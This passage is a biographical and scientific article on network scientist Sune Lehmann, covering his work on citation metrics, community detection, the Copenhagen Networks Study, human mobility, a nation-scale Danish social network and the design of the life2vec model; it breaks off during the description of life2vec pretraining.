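# Sune Lehmann: from physics and network science to life2vec

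## How did a physicist come to study social networks?

Sune Lehmann (born 1976) is a Danish physicist who studies human behaviour using large data sets. He is Professor of Networks and Complexity Science at DTU Compute, the department of applied mathematics and computer science at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), and Professor of Social Data Science at the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science (SODAS) at the University of Copenhagen. He also helped develop life2vec, a computer model that predicts outcomes in people's lives from Danish state records on its residents.

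Lehmann studies networks, which are sets of nodes, such as people, joined by links, such as friendships or phone calls. Many networks contain communities, groups whose members have denser links to each other than to the rest, such as a circle of friends or a set of proteins that work together in a cell. Because much of the data on people now comes from phones and websites, a good deal of this work belongs to computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large digital data sets and computer models. On his website, Lehmann describes his part of that field as using physics and machine learning to understand behaviour, sleep, academic performance and health.

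In a profile for DTU, Krull (2024) reports that Lehmann first studied philosophy, then chose physics because it let him observe the world and not only talk about it. According to his DTU staff page, *Sune Lehmann*, he took a B.Sc. (2001) and an M.Sc. (2003) in physics at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and a Ph.D. in complex networks at DTU (2007). Lars Kai Hansen, a DTU professor who later became a co-author of life2vec, supervised his doctoral thesis, *The Structure of Complex Networks* (2007). In an older biography for DTU, Lehmann wrote that his interests had "slowly shifted" towards networks and massive data sets.

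### Measuring scientists by their citations

Lehmann began moving toward social networks while he was still at the Niels Bohr Institute. Sociologists had studied them since the late 1960s, and physicists joined in around 2000. In *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics*, Lehmann and two physicists at the institute, Benny Lautrup and Andrew Jackson, explained that physicists had become involved because the methods of statistical physics had turned out to work on many complex systems. Physicists had already tried these methods on the web, phone calls, power grids and film casts. The three studied a network from their own field, in which every node is a physics paper and every link is a citation.

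They took their data in August 2002 from SPIRES, a database of high-energy physics literature, where 281,717 papers were usable. About 29% of these had no citations, while the top 4% had roughly half of all citations. To explain this uneven distribution, the three researchers adapted a growth model by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, in which new papers tend to cite papers that already have many citations. Two versions of the model fitted the data equally well.

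A distribution this lopsided makes it hard to sum up a scientist in one number, which hiring committees often want. In 2005 Jorge Hirsch, a physicist in San Diego, proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. He defined it as the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each, but not 21 papers with at least 21 citations each, has an h-index of 20.

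In *Measures for Measures*, a two-page article in *Nature*, Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup (2006) examined how reliable such numbers are. They separated two questions that people tend to confuse. Statistics can't settle whether ten papers with 100 citations each are worth more than one paper with 1,000, because that is a value judgement, but whether a measure can distinguish one scientist from another with any certainty is a factual question.

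Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup (2005), in *Measures and Mismeasures of Scientific Quality*, the preprint behind the article, set out the test. They used the 5,787 authors in the theory section of SPIRES who had at least 25 papers. They ranked these authors by some measure, say the median number of citations per paper, and cut the ranking into ten equal groups. For each group α they worked out P(i | α), the chance that a paper by one of its members falls in citation class i (no citations, a few, many and so on). Then they took each author's whole record, with nᵢ papers in class i, and used Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that it came from each group:

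P(α | record) ∝ p(α) × ∏ᵢ P(i | α)^nᵢ

Here p(α) is the share of authors in the group. If the measure captures something real about citation records, the calculation assigns most authors to their original group rather than spreading them across the others. As a control, the three physicists also sorted authors alphabetically, since a citation record should contain no information about a surname.

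They scored the scatter from 0, where the group is certain, to 1, where the calculation is no better than a blind guess. Alphabetical order scored 0.998, as it should. Papers per year and the h-index scored only slightly better, between 0.85 and 0.92. The mean, median and maximum number of citations all scored between 0.49 and 0.58, and the physicists judged the median the most balanced. Even with a good measure, they needed about 50 papers to place an author with confidence, and authors in the middle groups remained hard to separate because so many are nearly alike.

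Hirsch's index grows over a career, so Lehmann and his co-authors divided it by the number of years between an author's first and last paper. The measure that failed was therefore h per year of career, which differs somewhat from the number scientists put on their CVs. In a longer version, *A Quantitative Analysis of Measures of Quality in Science*, Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup conceded that this correction works badly for people with long gaps between papers, and proposed dividing by the number of papers as well.

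Hirsch (2007), in *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, answered with a different test. He took 50 physicists who had begun publishing around 1980 and compared their first 12 years with their next 12. The h-index from the early period correlated at 0.60 with citations to the later papers (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.21 for mean citations per paper. The early and late values of that mean correlated at only 0.23, which fits poorly with the finding of Lehmann and his co-authors that an author's early papers draw citations in much the same pattern as the later ones. Hirsch's sample was small and came from another branch of physics. Still, his test is closer to the task of a committee judging how a candidate will do next, because he used the first half of each career to predict the second, while Lehmann, Jackson and Lautrup sorted authors by records they already had in full.

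Neither side changed its position, and Lehmann, Lautrup and Jackson (2009) repeated in *Comment* that the h-index is "little better than a random ranking of authors". Universities kept using it, and Fraumann and Mutz (2021), in *The h-index*, report that it is widely used and that scholars still dispute its value.

### Finding groups in a network

Lehmann's other early line of work, with Hansen at DTU, concerned communities. If a computer has only a list of links, how can it find the groups? The best-known method in the mid-2000s was to maximise modularity, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan had introduced. Modularity counts the links inside the proposed groups and subtracts the number that chance alone would put there:

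Q = (1/2m) × Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m], summed over all pairs i, j in the same group

In this formula, m is the number of links in the network, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 if not, and kᵢ is the number of links node i has. Two nodes with many links are more likely to be linked by chance, so a link between them counts for less.

Even a small network has far too many possible divisions to check. In *Deterministic Modularity Optimization*, Lehmann and Hansen addressed this problem with a method from physics. A material that cools slowly tends to settle into its state of lowest energy, and a computer can imitate this process by treating the best division as that state. Programs usually do this through long runs of random moves, but Lehmann and Hansen used a mean-field method, in which each node has a probability of belonging to each group and the computer repeatedly updates these probabilities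 from the average state of the other nodes. On artificial networks with known groups, their method did better than earlier ones that also avoided randomness.

They acknowledged a weakness of modularity that Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy had pointed out. In a very large network, almost no links are expected by chance between two small groups, so a single link can be enough for modularity maximization to merge them. Finding the division with the highest modularity has also remained difficult. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compared eight fast approximate methods with an exact one on 80 networks. On average, the fast methods found the best division in only 19.4% of cases.

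Modularity also puts every node in exactly one group, although people often belong to several. Lehmann, Schwartz and Hansen (2007), in *Bi-clique Communities*, dropped that restriction for networks with two kinds of node, such as actors and films. Researchers often simplify such a network by linking any two actors who have shared a film. Four actors who made one film together then look the same as four actors who made six films, each with a different pair of them. Lehmann and his co-authors instead kept both kinds of node. They looked for small blocks in which every actor appears in every film, and merged two blocks of the same size if they differed by at most one actor and one film. An actor can belong to several communities, and each community includes the films that connect its actors. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) includes the method among the ways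 to find groups in two-type networks.

### Boston and Barabási

Lehmann was working in Boston by the time of the actors-and-films paper. His first post there was at Barabási's Center for Complex Network Research at Northeastern University, and he was also affiliated with the Center for Cancer Systems Biology at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. He then moved to Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science and Northeastern's College of Computer and Information Science.

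Lehmann's American years ran from 2007 to 2010. The fact box in Krull's profile most likely covers only the start of them, since it lists him as a postdoc in 2007–2008 and at DTU only from 2010, leaving a gap of more than a year. His 2009 comment on citation statistics still gives his address as Barabási's centre, and a Northeastern press release, *What's in a tweet?* (2010), describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the computer science college in July 2010.

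Lehmann credits Barabási with changing his outlook. He told Krull that Barabási "was driven by the idea of exploring data from the world around us", which was quite unlike the theory-centred physics Lehmann had grown up with. He came to think that the patterns in data on human behaviour are often richer than the theories people invent. He says he now reverses the usual order by looking at a data set first and only then picking a question he can answer well with it.

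This account is a little too neat, because Lehmann had analysed hundreds of thousands of citation records, and fitted a version of Barabási's model to them, years before he moved to Boston. But those were physicists' records, and he was asking a physicist's question about the form of a distribution. In Boston he got access to data on how ordinary people call each other and what they write.

### Communities of links

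The best-known result of those years came from a puzzle about overlapping communities. Most people belong to a family, a workplace and a group of friends at the same time. When every node in a network belongs to several groups, the usual definition of a community fails, because the members of any one group can have far more links to outsiders than to each other. A single tree of groups and subgroups does not work either, since each person would need to be on several branches.

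In *Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann proposed grouping a network's links instead of its nodes. They reasoned that a person has many roles, but a link between two people usually exists for one main reason, such as family or work. Each link can therefore go in a single group, and each person belongs to every group that contains one of their links.

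To sort links one needs a way to say how alike two of them are. Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann compared only links that share a node. Take the links i–k and j–k, which meet at k. For the two outer ends, i and j, list each node together with its neighbours, then divide the number of nodes that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard similarity:

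S = |n₊(i) ∩ n₊(j)| / |n₊(i) ∪ n₊(j)|

where n₊(i) is the list for node i. Two friends of mine who move in the same circle give a high value, and a cousin and a colleague who have only me in common give a low one.

Two triangles that share a corner illustrate the method. Let A, B and C form one triangle and C, D and E the other. The links A–C and B–C meet at C, and their outer ends, A and B, have identical lists (A, B, C), so the links' similarity is 3/3 = 1. The links A–B and A–C meet at A. Their outer ends are B, whose list is A, B and C, and C, whose list contains all five nodes, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The links A–C and C–D belong to different triangles and meet at C. The lists of A and D share only C out of five nodes, so the similarity is 1/5 = 0.2.

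The computer now merges links, starting with the most similar, and records the merges as a tree. Cutting the tree at a given similarity yields a set of communities. To choose where to cut, Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann introduced the partition density, D. A community with m links and n nodes needs at least n − 1 links to be connected and can have at most n(n − 1)/2. Its density is the position of m between these limits, from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum. A single link on its own is given a density of 0. D is the average density of all communities, weighted by their number of links, and the best cut is the one with the highest D.

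| Cut at a similarity | Communities of links | Partition density D |
|---|---|---|
| between 0.6 and 1 | A–C with B–C; C–D with C–E; A–B alone; D–E alone | 0 |
| between 0.2 and 0.6 | the triangle A, B, C; the triangle C, D, E | 1 |
| below 0.2 | all six links together | 1/3 |

The middle cut has the highest D. It returns the two triangles, and C belongs to both without any special rule for overlap. Each community's density depends only on its own links and nodes, not on the size of the rest of the network, so D avoids modularity's problem of fusing communities together.

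Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann tested the method against three established ones on 11 networks, including protein interactions in yeast, word associations and a large mobile phone network. They judged the groups using outside information about the nodes, such as the known functions of proteins. Link communities had the best total score on every network. The margin deserves some caution, because two of the four components of that score reward overlap, and clique percolation was the only rival method designed to produce overlapping groups.

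In the phone network, members of the same community tended to live near each other, although the method had no information about location. Cuts above the best level picked out small groups inside cities, and cuts below it gave larger, regional ones. Phone users also belonged to a fairly narrow range of communities, which the three researchers attributed to limits on people's time and social lives. In the chemistry of a cell, substances such as water belong to a great many communities. The researchers acknowledged in *Nature* that Tim Evans and Renaud Lambiotte had independently developed a similar link-based approach.

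### The mood of Twitter

In the summer of 2010 Lehmann reached a much larger public with a set of maps. He made them with Alan Mislove, a computer scientist at Northeastern; Yong-Yeol Ahn, his co-author on link communities; and Jukka-Pekka Onnela and J. Niels Rosenquist of Harvard Medical School. They used over 300 million tweets from September 2006 to August 2009, which another research group had collected.

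The team scored the mood of tweets using ANEW, a list of English words that psychologists had rated by how each makes people feel. A tweet with "love" or "triumph" in it got a high score, and one with "hell" or "death" got a low one. The team worked out where users lived, averaged the scores hour by hour for each state, and drew a map of the country with each region's area in proportion to its number of tweets. Mislove explained in the press release that on an ordinary map, thinly populated states would fill much of the picture with swings in mood score that came from having too few tweets.

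On the project's website, Mislove, Lehmann and Ahn report that mood was highest in the early morning and late evening. Over the week, it peaked on Sunday morning and was lowest on Thursday evening. The West Coast was happier than the East Coast and followed the same daily curve three hours later, which matches the time difference between them. The daily curve therefore seems to depend on local time rather than on events that the whole country hears about at once.

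CBS News' *Twitter Mood* fairly remarked that the maps appeared to confirm conventional wisdom. They were interesting for their method, which needed no questionnaire. The daily rhythm has held up. Scott Golder and Michael Macy of Cornell University had independently found similar variations, and Yong (2011), in *Twitter as a giant global mood ring*, describes their later study of half a billion tweets from 84 countries, where good mood again peaked early in the morning and near midnight. The coast-to-coast gap is harder to interpret, because a word list cannot detect irony and people on the two coasts may differ in how they write as much as in how they feel.

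In 2011 the same five researchers, including Mislove and Lehmann, studied who was tweeting. *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users* compared a set of users equal to more than 1% of the US population with the country as a whole, by place, gender and race or ethnicity, and found a very uneven sample. According to a summary of their results in *Who Watches (and Shares) What on YouTube?* (2013), populous counties were over-represented and sparsely populated ones under-represented, and men outnumbered women, especially among early adopters. The tweets behind the mood maps dated from those early years, so the "national mood" of 2010 was largely that of city-dwellers, with men over-represented. The 2011 paper lists Lehmann's affiliation as DTU, where he soon began collecting his own data by handing out 1,000 smartphones to students.

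## What did he learn from a thousand smartphones?

Lehmann joined DTU in 2010. Krull describes him as a young assistant professor in 2012, and the older biography on his DTU page lists him as an associate professor working on a large phone experiment. He was a professor at both DTU and SODAS by February 2022, when SODAS (2022) announced that he had won a research prize.

The phone experiment was the Copenhagen Networks Study, or SensibleDTU. Many large studies of social networks at the time relied on phone companies' records, as Lehmann had in his work on link communities. Stopczynski, Sekara and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of such records in *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* (2014). The records leave out any contact the same two people have in person, by email or on Facebook. They also miss most links, because a link is recorded only if both people are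 customers of the same company. A company with a fifth of the population as customers would have records of only about 4% of the links (0.2 × 0.2). Lehmann's team therefore set out to collect many kinds of data on one group of people who mostly knew each other.

### Handing out the phones

In 2012 the team gave about 200 phones to students in four degree programmes, which it chose through a contest for the best research ideas. The students got the phones three to four weeks into the term, too late to record how they first met. For the 2013 round the team had 1,000 phones and sent a leaflet with DTU's letters of acceptance, so that some students could have a phone before classes began. The team had handed out about 500 phones by the first weeks of term, and then invited older students too. According to *Overnight smartphone use*, a later health study based on the same data, 979 of the 3,329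 students invited in 2013 accepted (29%).

Participants paid a small deposit and agreed to use the phone as their main one. The table shows what the team collected from 2013, as described by Stopczynski and colleagues and in *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2019).

| Source | What the team collected | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | which other phones were within about 10 metres | every 5 minutes |
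| Location | the phone's position | every 5 minutes |
| Calls and texts | who contacted whom, when, and the length of calls | daily |
| Facebook (optional) | friendships and activity | daily |
| Questionnaire | 310 questions on personality, health and social life | every semester |

A Bluetooth signal between two students' phones is an imperfect sign of a meeting, since the students can sit ten metres apart and never speak. Phones also can't record why a friendship forms or ends, so an anthropologist spent a year with about 60 of the students, joining their classes, trips and parties.

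The early results supported the decision to use several sources. In a preprint of the study paper, *Measuring large-scale social networks with high resolution* (2014), the team reported that students who called many people also tended to text many people (a correlation of 0.75). But on average, only 37% of the people a student called or texted were contacted both ways. A researcher with call records alone would have missed many of these ties.

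Two grants paid for the work. The Villum Foundation, a Danish private foundation, gave Lehmann a Young Investigator Grant for his project High Resolution Networks. A University of Copenhagen grant funded the expansion to 1,000 phones as part of Social Fabric, a project led by the economist David Dreyer Lassen with Lehmann as co-leader. That grant covered the phones and technical staff.

### Consent and privacy

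The Danish Data Protection Agency approved the study, and every participant gave consent and could withdraw and have their data deleted. The team stored names separately from the data. Stopczynski and colleagues admitted that few students asked about privacy and that most accepted whatever terms they saw. To make their consent better informed, the team built a website where students could look at their own records. One student withdrew after using such tools.

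Studying people who know each other created a harder problem. If one student's phone records a meeting of three, it reveals where the other two were, even without any data from their phones. Choosing not to share their own data therefore only partly protects students.

In 2019, Sapiezynski and colleagues published only four weeks of the data, covering more than 700 students. They left out locations and calendar dates, which an outsider could have matched with public posts or address lists. They had also waited more than two years, the European Union's limit on how long phone companies keep call records, so that the data would be hard to match with those records.

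### Groups in plain sight

Lehmann had spent years on algorithms for finding overlapping communities, but he hardly needed them for the phone data. Over a whole day, a student's links to classmates, friends and flatmates merge into one tangled network. But nobody can be in two places at once, so within any five minutes each student is in one group at most, and the groups are clearly separate.

In *Fundamental structures of dynamic social networks* (2015), Sekara, Stopczynski and Lehmann followed 814 students from January to the end of May 2014. They treated every set of phones connected through Bluetooth in a five-minute slice as a group, then matched the groups from one slice to the next. They called each matched group a gathering, and studied those with three or more people.

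People drifted in and out of gatherings, but a core usually stayed. To test this, the researchers ranked the members of each gathering by how much of the time they were present and looked for a gap between the regulars and the rest. They counted a group as having a core if its gap was more than one standard deviation above the average gap in lists of random attendance. By this test, 97.6% of 7,320 groups had a core. Some random lists would also pass this low threshold, but far fewer than 97.6% of them.

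The same cores met again over weeks and months. On average, students had 2.7 cores that met mostly on campus, and most had only one or two that met elsewhere. Before a meeting, members called and texted more than usual, and the increase was larger at weekends, when no timetable brought them together.

Prediction is a better test of whether cores are real. The researchers identified cores without the May data, then tested them on evenings, nights and weekends in May. When two members of a three-person core were together, the third arrived within an hour in close to 50% of cases. The figure was below 10% for groups of three in which one person had merely met both of the others on some day. In random groups of three, two people being together did not predict the third's arrival.

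Sekara and colleagues also found that on Friday and Saturday nights students went to the most varied places but had the fewest companions. This result is less secure. The phones recorded only meetings between participants, so an evening with friends from outside DTU would look like an evening with few companions. The researchers acknowledged this and checked that the cores also visited more varied places on those nights. But Sapiezynski and colleagues later reported that, in the four weeks of data they released, records were most often missing on Friday nights, partly because students out late had not charged their phones.

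### About 25 places

Earlier research had found that people keep returning to a few places but never stop discovering new ones. Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2016) used the location data to study what happens to a person's list of familiar places over a year or more. Their paper, *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018. They counted a place as familiar if someone had been there at least twice in the past 20 weeks and had spent an average of more than 10 minutes a week there.

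People typically had about 25 places on their list, and that number stayed level. They kept adding new places (the students added about 15% of those they discovered) and dropped others at the same rate. Some people have more than 25, although Krull calls it a maximum.

The 851 students in the analysis were a small part of the evidence. The largest data set came from about 36,000 users of Lifelog, a Sony phone app, over 19 months. Two smaller ones covered about 185 volunteers around Lausanne in Switzerland and 94 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The number held steady in all four data sets, and it matched across them once the researchers had adjusted for gaps in the data.

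The researchers tested whether 25 is simply the number of places that fit into a week by cutting each person's record into days and shuffling the days. The number of familiar places was steady in the shuffled records too, so steadiness alone is not surprising. But the real number was typically at least 30% lower than the shuffled one, and real people gradually replaced their familiar places, while those in the shuffled records never changed. Something other than time therefore seems to limit the number of familiar places.

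The researchers suggested a link with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's idea that the mind can maintain only a limited number of relationships. People with more familiar places had more contacts by phone and text, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.54. This is weak evidence for a mental limit, because outgoing students had more of both.

### Neighbourhoods, cities and regions

Physicists had found that the lengths of people's trips follow a power law, in which short trips are common, long ones are rare and no length is typical. But geographers describe life in terms of neighbourhoods, cities and regions, which do have typical sizes.

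Alessandretti, Aslak and Lehmann (2021), in *The Scales of Human Mobility*, a version of their 2020 article in *Nature*, argued that both are right. In their model each person's world consists of nested containers, such as a building inside a neighbourhood inside a city. A trip takes two choices. The person first picks a level, for instance "another neighbourhood in this city", and then a destination at that level, with popular places more likely:

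P(j → k) = p × ∏ a

Here P(j → k) is the probability of going from place j to place k, p is the probability of travelling at that level, and the a's are the attractions of the containers the person enters on the way down to k. p depends on how far from home the person already is, since someone abroad is more likely to cross a border than someone at home. Each level has its own range of distances, and together the ranges give something close to a power law.

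The researchers fitted the model to about 700,000 phone users around the world and to the DTU students. People had four levels on average. Above the level of single places, the median widths of the containers were about 3, 27, 88 and 162 km, but sizes varied widely from person to person. Judging by the reported spread, the smallest container is between roughly 0.7 and 14 km wide for about two-thirds of people.

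To test the model, the researchers fitted it to one year of each person's movements, generated artificial trips and compared them with the person's real trips in the following year. The artificial trips were more realistic than those from a leading earlier model, which Barabási had helped to develop. In 48 of 53 countries women had smaller containers than men, and in 21 they had significantly more levels. The gap in the number of levels tended to be larger in countries with more gender inequality.

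### Distance without geography

Lehmann's latest work on movement studies Denmark using registry data, the records the Danish state keeps on every resident, instead of phone data. Boucherie, Maier and Lehmann (2024), in *Decomposing geographical and universal aspects of human mobility*, analysed 39 million changes of home between 1986 and 2020, using 3.3 million addresses, each located to within two metres. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in September 2025 under the title *Decoupling geographical constraints from human mobility*.

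At first the data looked untidy, with a peak at around 180 km. As Lehmann explains in DTU's *There is a hidden simplicity behind how people move* (2025), people can move only to where there are homes. The peak is there because about 180 km separates Copenhagen from Aarhus, Denmark's two largest cities. To remove this effect, the researchers borrowed a tool that physicists use to describe how particles are spaced in a material:

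f(r) ∝ π(r) × p(r)

In this formula, f(r) is the number of moves over a distance r, p(r) is the number of pairs of addresses that far apart, and π(r) is the effect of distance itself. Dividing f(r) by p(r) leaves π(r), which was almost exactly 1/r (the fitted exponent was 0.98) from 10 metres to 500 km. A home twice as far away is half as likely to be the destination. If there are 1,000 homes 10 km away and 4,000 homes 20 km away, twice as many people will move the longer distance, because there are four times as many homes there and each is half as likely to be chosen.

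The formula also helps settle an old dispute over whether distance discourages people from moving or whether they take the nearest opportunities. It separates the two factors, with distance in π(r) and opportunities in p(r).

For moves that start in a single town, Boucherie and colleagues instead found two power laws, with exponents of about 0.6 at short range and 2 beyond it. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the chance of choosing a given home by about a third within a town, but by three-quarters farther out. When the researchers simulated many towns of different sizes and added up the moves, they got the 1/r law again. That law therefore describes moves across a whole country, not how a household chooses a home. *Diversity of individual mobility patterns and emergence of aggregated scaling laws*, an earlier study by other researchers, warns against inferring individual behavior from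 such totals.

The team found similar patterns in moves between French towns and in daily trips within Houston, Singapore and San Francisco. However, in *Distance-amplified power-law distributions better characterize human long-distance travel*, Bankhamer, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined over a million long trips in Germany, the United States and Britain and found that their lengths depart from a typical power law. This does not directly contradict the earlier work, since the 2026 study covered trips instead of changes of home, and Lehmann's team also saw no clean law in the raw distances.

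### What students can and can't show

The DTU students were young, and 77% of the participants were men, compared with 68% of all the university's first-year students that year. Sekara and colleagues write that the students do not represent society, and expect that the restless Friday nights partly reflect their age. The data are therefore unsuitable for estimating how many friends Danes have or how often they go out.

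A random sample of 1,000 Danes would have been useless for studying how groups form and dissolve, because hardly any of them would ever have met. The study needed people who saw each other daily. Data from outside the study support some of its findings better than others. The 25 places and the nested containers also appear in much larger groups of phone users, although owners of a particular company's phones are not a random sample either. There is less outside evidence for gatherings. In *Fundamental Structures in Dynamic Communication Networks* (2019), Lehmann shows them in one workplace as well as at DTU. The finding that a third friend arrives within the hour half the time is still based only on data from the students.

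### Looking at the data first

Lehmann tends to look at a data set before choosing a question, which suits a study like this one. The team had topics in mind when it collected the data, including friendship, movement and the spread of disease, but researchers have since used the records to study sleep, grades and differences between women and men, which were not among the original aims. Lehmann told Krull that his niche is "more about breadth than depth" and that he has a gut feeling for which ideas are promising.

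Someone who searches a large data set for a good question may find a pattern that is there by chance. The usual 5% significance threshold produces an average of one false discovery in every 20 comparisons where there is no real effect.

The papers include several safeguards against false findings. Sekara and colleagues set aside a month of data, and Alessandretti, Aslak and Lehmann set aside a year. Alessandretti, Aslak and Lehmann also tested their method on artificial trips without nested containers and found just one level, so the method does not find multiple levels in all data. In the study of familiar places, Alessandretti and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, but this did little to support their main claim that nothing changed, because the correction makes changes harder to detect. The agreement between four data sets, three of them collected by other groups, is much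 better evidence. Readers still can't know how many other patterns the researchers looked for and dropped.

### The Social Complexity Lab

Laura Alessandretti, the first author of both phone-based mobility studies, is now an associate professor at DTU Compute and leads the Social Complexity Lab with Lehmann. According to Krull, Lehmann sets Thursdays aside to talk with the group's members in person, which saves a lot of email. On Fridays the whole group has lunch together, then holds a meeting where everyone speaks. Lehmann likes to start by describing his own mistakes so that others will describe theirs. In 2023 the Danish Young Academy named the lab Research Environment of the Year from among 29 nominees.

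In 2022, SODAS announced that Lehmann had received the EliteForsk award, one of Denmark's most important for researchers, for his work on computer, biological and social networks. According to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Major award and tribute to five outstanding researchers* (2022), each of the five winners received DKK 1.2 million, with 1 million for research and 200,000 for the winner personally.

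## How did this work lead to life2vec?

The economist David Dreyer Lassen, who led the project behind the expansion to 1,000 smartphones, also worked with Lehmann to move from studying students to studying the whole of Denmark. By 2020 Lassen directed SODAS, where Lehmann also worked. Some biographies give Lehmann's title in Copenhagen as adjunct professor of sociology and others as professor of social data science, while Lehmann (2025) calls himself Professor of Data Science in his talk slides, *life2vec*.

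In March 2020 the Villum Foundation, which had already supported the phone experiment, gave the two men DKK 19.7 million for a five-year project, Nation-scale social networks. The grant came from Villum Synergy, a new programme for pairs of researchers, one from computer science, statistics or applied mathematics and one from another field. According to the foundation's *Setting Synergy in motion* (2020), 13 established partnerships applied for full grants and two got them. Lassen told SODAS that working across disciplines had been "at times challenging".

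Lassen and Lehmann wanted to know how much social networks help explain differences in wealth, education, crime and employment. SODAS's *Nation-scale social networks* describes their plan to combine registry data from 1980 onwards with large network data sets, such as mobile payment records. Statistics Denmark, which manages the registry data for researchers, joined as a partner.

life2vec came out of this project, and its creators name the grant as their funding. Yet the model contains no information about who knows whom. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, the life2vec paper, mentions one way to connect the two: researchers could attach the model's numerical summary of each person to that person's node in a network of the Danish population.

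### A network of everyone in Denmark

Cremers, Kohler and colleagues (2025) have since built that network, which they describe in *Unveiling the social fabric through a temporal, nation-scale social network*. It connects about 7.2 million people who lived in Denmark between 2008 and 2021. Over a decade, these people had more than 1.4 billion relations as family, household members, neighbours, colleagues or classmates. Lehmann and Lassen were two of the four researchers who came up with the idea.

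A link in this network means that two people had a good chance to meet, but they may never have met. In the 2024 preprint *Unveiling the Social Fabric*, Cremers and colleagues point out that this distinction matters most in workplaces with thousands of employees. The original plan included mobile payments, which would have been evidence of actual contact, but the published network lacks them.

To keep the network manageable, the team gave every workplace, household and study programme its own node and linked people to these nodes. A class of 30 needs 435 links if every pair of classmates is linked, but only 30 if each student is linked to the class. Over ten years, this method cut the number of classmate links by up to 98%. Lehmann had also kept two kinds of node in his earlier work on actors and films.

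Among pairs who shared a household in 2021, 5.1% had been colleagues at some point in the previous ten years. At any given age, people with higher incomes tended to have more connections. The average distance between two random people was 5.6 steps, close to the "six degrees of separation", but this figure depends on the length the researchers chose for each type of link. They counted a household member as a third of a step away and a neighbour as one and a half. When every link counted as one step, the average was 4.3.

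### An earlier model that learned from emoji

Lehmann had used the main idea behind life2vec before, which is to train a model on a task with plenty of data and then adapt it to a task with very little. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017), Lehmann and his co-authors wanted a computer to recognise emotion and sarcasm in text. Examples labelled by people were scarce, and two of their data sets had only 250 for training.

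Emoji, however, were plentiful. The researchers took 1.2 billion tweets, removed the emoji and trained a model, DeepMoji, to predict which of 64 emoji each tweet had contained. They then adapted the model to eight small data sets and beat the best earlier method on all of them. DeepMoji correctly classified 93% of YouTube comments as positive or negative, compared with 75% for the same network without the emoji training.

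The life2vec team took the model's design mainly from BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and does not cite DeepMoji. The resemblance between DeepMoji and life2vec does not prove that one led to the other.

### The team

Germans Savcisens, a doctoral student at DTU, developed life2vec between September 2020 and October 2023. He is first author on *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad et al., 2024), which appeared online in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2023. According to the paper, he and Lehmann conceived and designed the analysis, and Savcisens wrote the software and ran it.

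Lehmann refined the statistics with Lars Kai Hansen, his former doctoral supervisor, and Laust Hvas Mortensen of Statistics Denmark. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen helped design the transformer. Rogers, Hansen and Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, helped audit the model. Ingo Zettler and Lau Lilleholt, psychologists at the University of Copenhagen, supplied the personality data.

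In his slides, Lehmann says that life2vec has "no fancy new methods" and combines existing technology. The new parts were the data and the decision to treat a life as a text.

### Turning a life into text

BERT learns a language by filling in missing words. To use the same method on people's lives, Savcisens and colleagues invented a language in which each event is a sentence and each detail of the event is a word, or token. The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, including 704 for diagnoses, 359 for job types, 290 for industries and 100 for income levels.

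Take Karen, an invented woman born in March 1975. In the summer of 2012 she leaves her job as a flight attendant to become a travel consultant, and in September she breaks her wrist. The model receives roughly this:

| Record | Tokens | Age | Days since 1 January 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, 30 June | travel attendant; aviation; Odense; income level 48 | 37 | 1,642 |
| Salary, 31 July | travel consultant; travel agencies; Odense; income level 55 | 37 | 1,673 |
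| Hospital, 3 September | wrist or hand fracture; outpatient; urgent | 37 | 1,707 |

The registries have a record for each payment a person receives. Karen's job change appears only as a difference between June and July, since no token means "changed jobs". Her sequence opens with a sentence giving her sex, her month and year of birth, and whether she comes from Denmark. A sequence can hold up to 2,560 tokens. About 1% of people had longer sequences, so the team dropped their oldest events.

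### How the model learns

The model stores each token as an embedding, a list of 280 numbers, which are random at first. It adds further numbers for Karen's age and the date, so a fracture at 37 differs from a fracture at 64. The transformer then adjusts each token's list according to the other tokens in her life, using a calculation known as attention:

Att(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

For every token, the model computes three lists of length d: a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). Multiplying Q by K compares each query with every key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new list is the average of all the values, weighted accordingly. The numbers for Karen's fracture can therefore come to reflect her job.

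For a sequence of 2,560 tokens, this requires about 6.5 million comparisons. The team therefore used the exact calculation only among 38 neighbouring tokens and a faster approximation across the whole life.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns how lives usually go, without any information about who later died. The program picks 30% of the tokens at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts what they were. If "travel consultant" is missing from Karen's July record, the travel agency in the same record is a strong clue and her airline job in June is a weaker one. In a tenth of cases, the program also reorders the events but leaves the dates in place, either reversing the whole life or swapping random pairs. The model has to detect the change, which teaches it the usual order of events.

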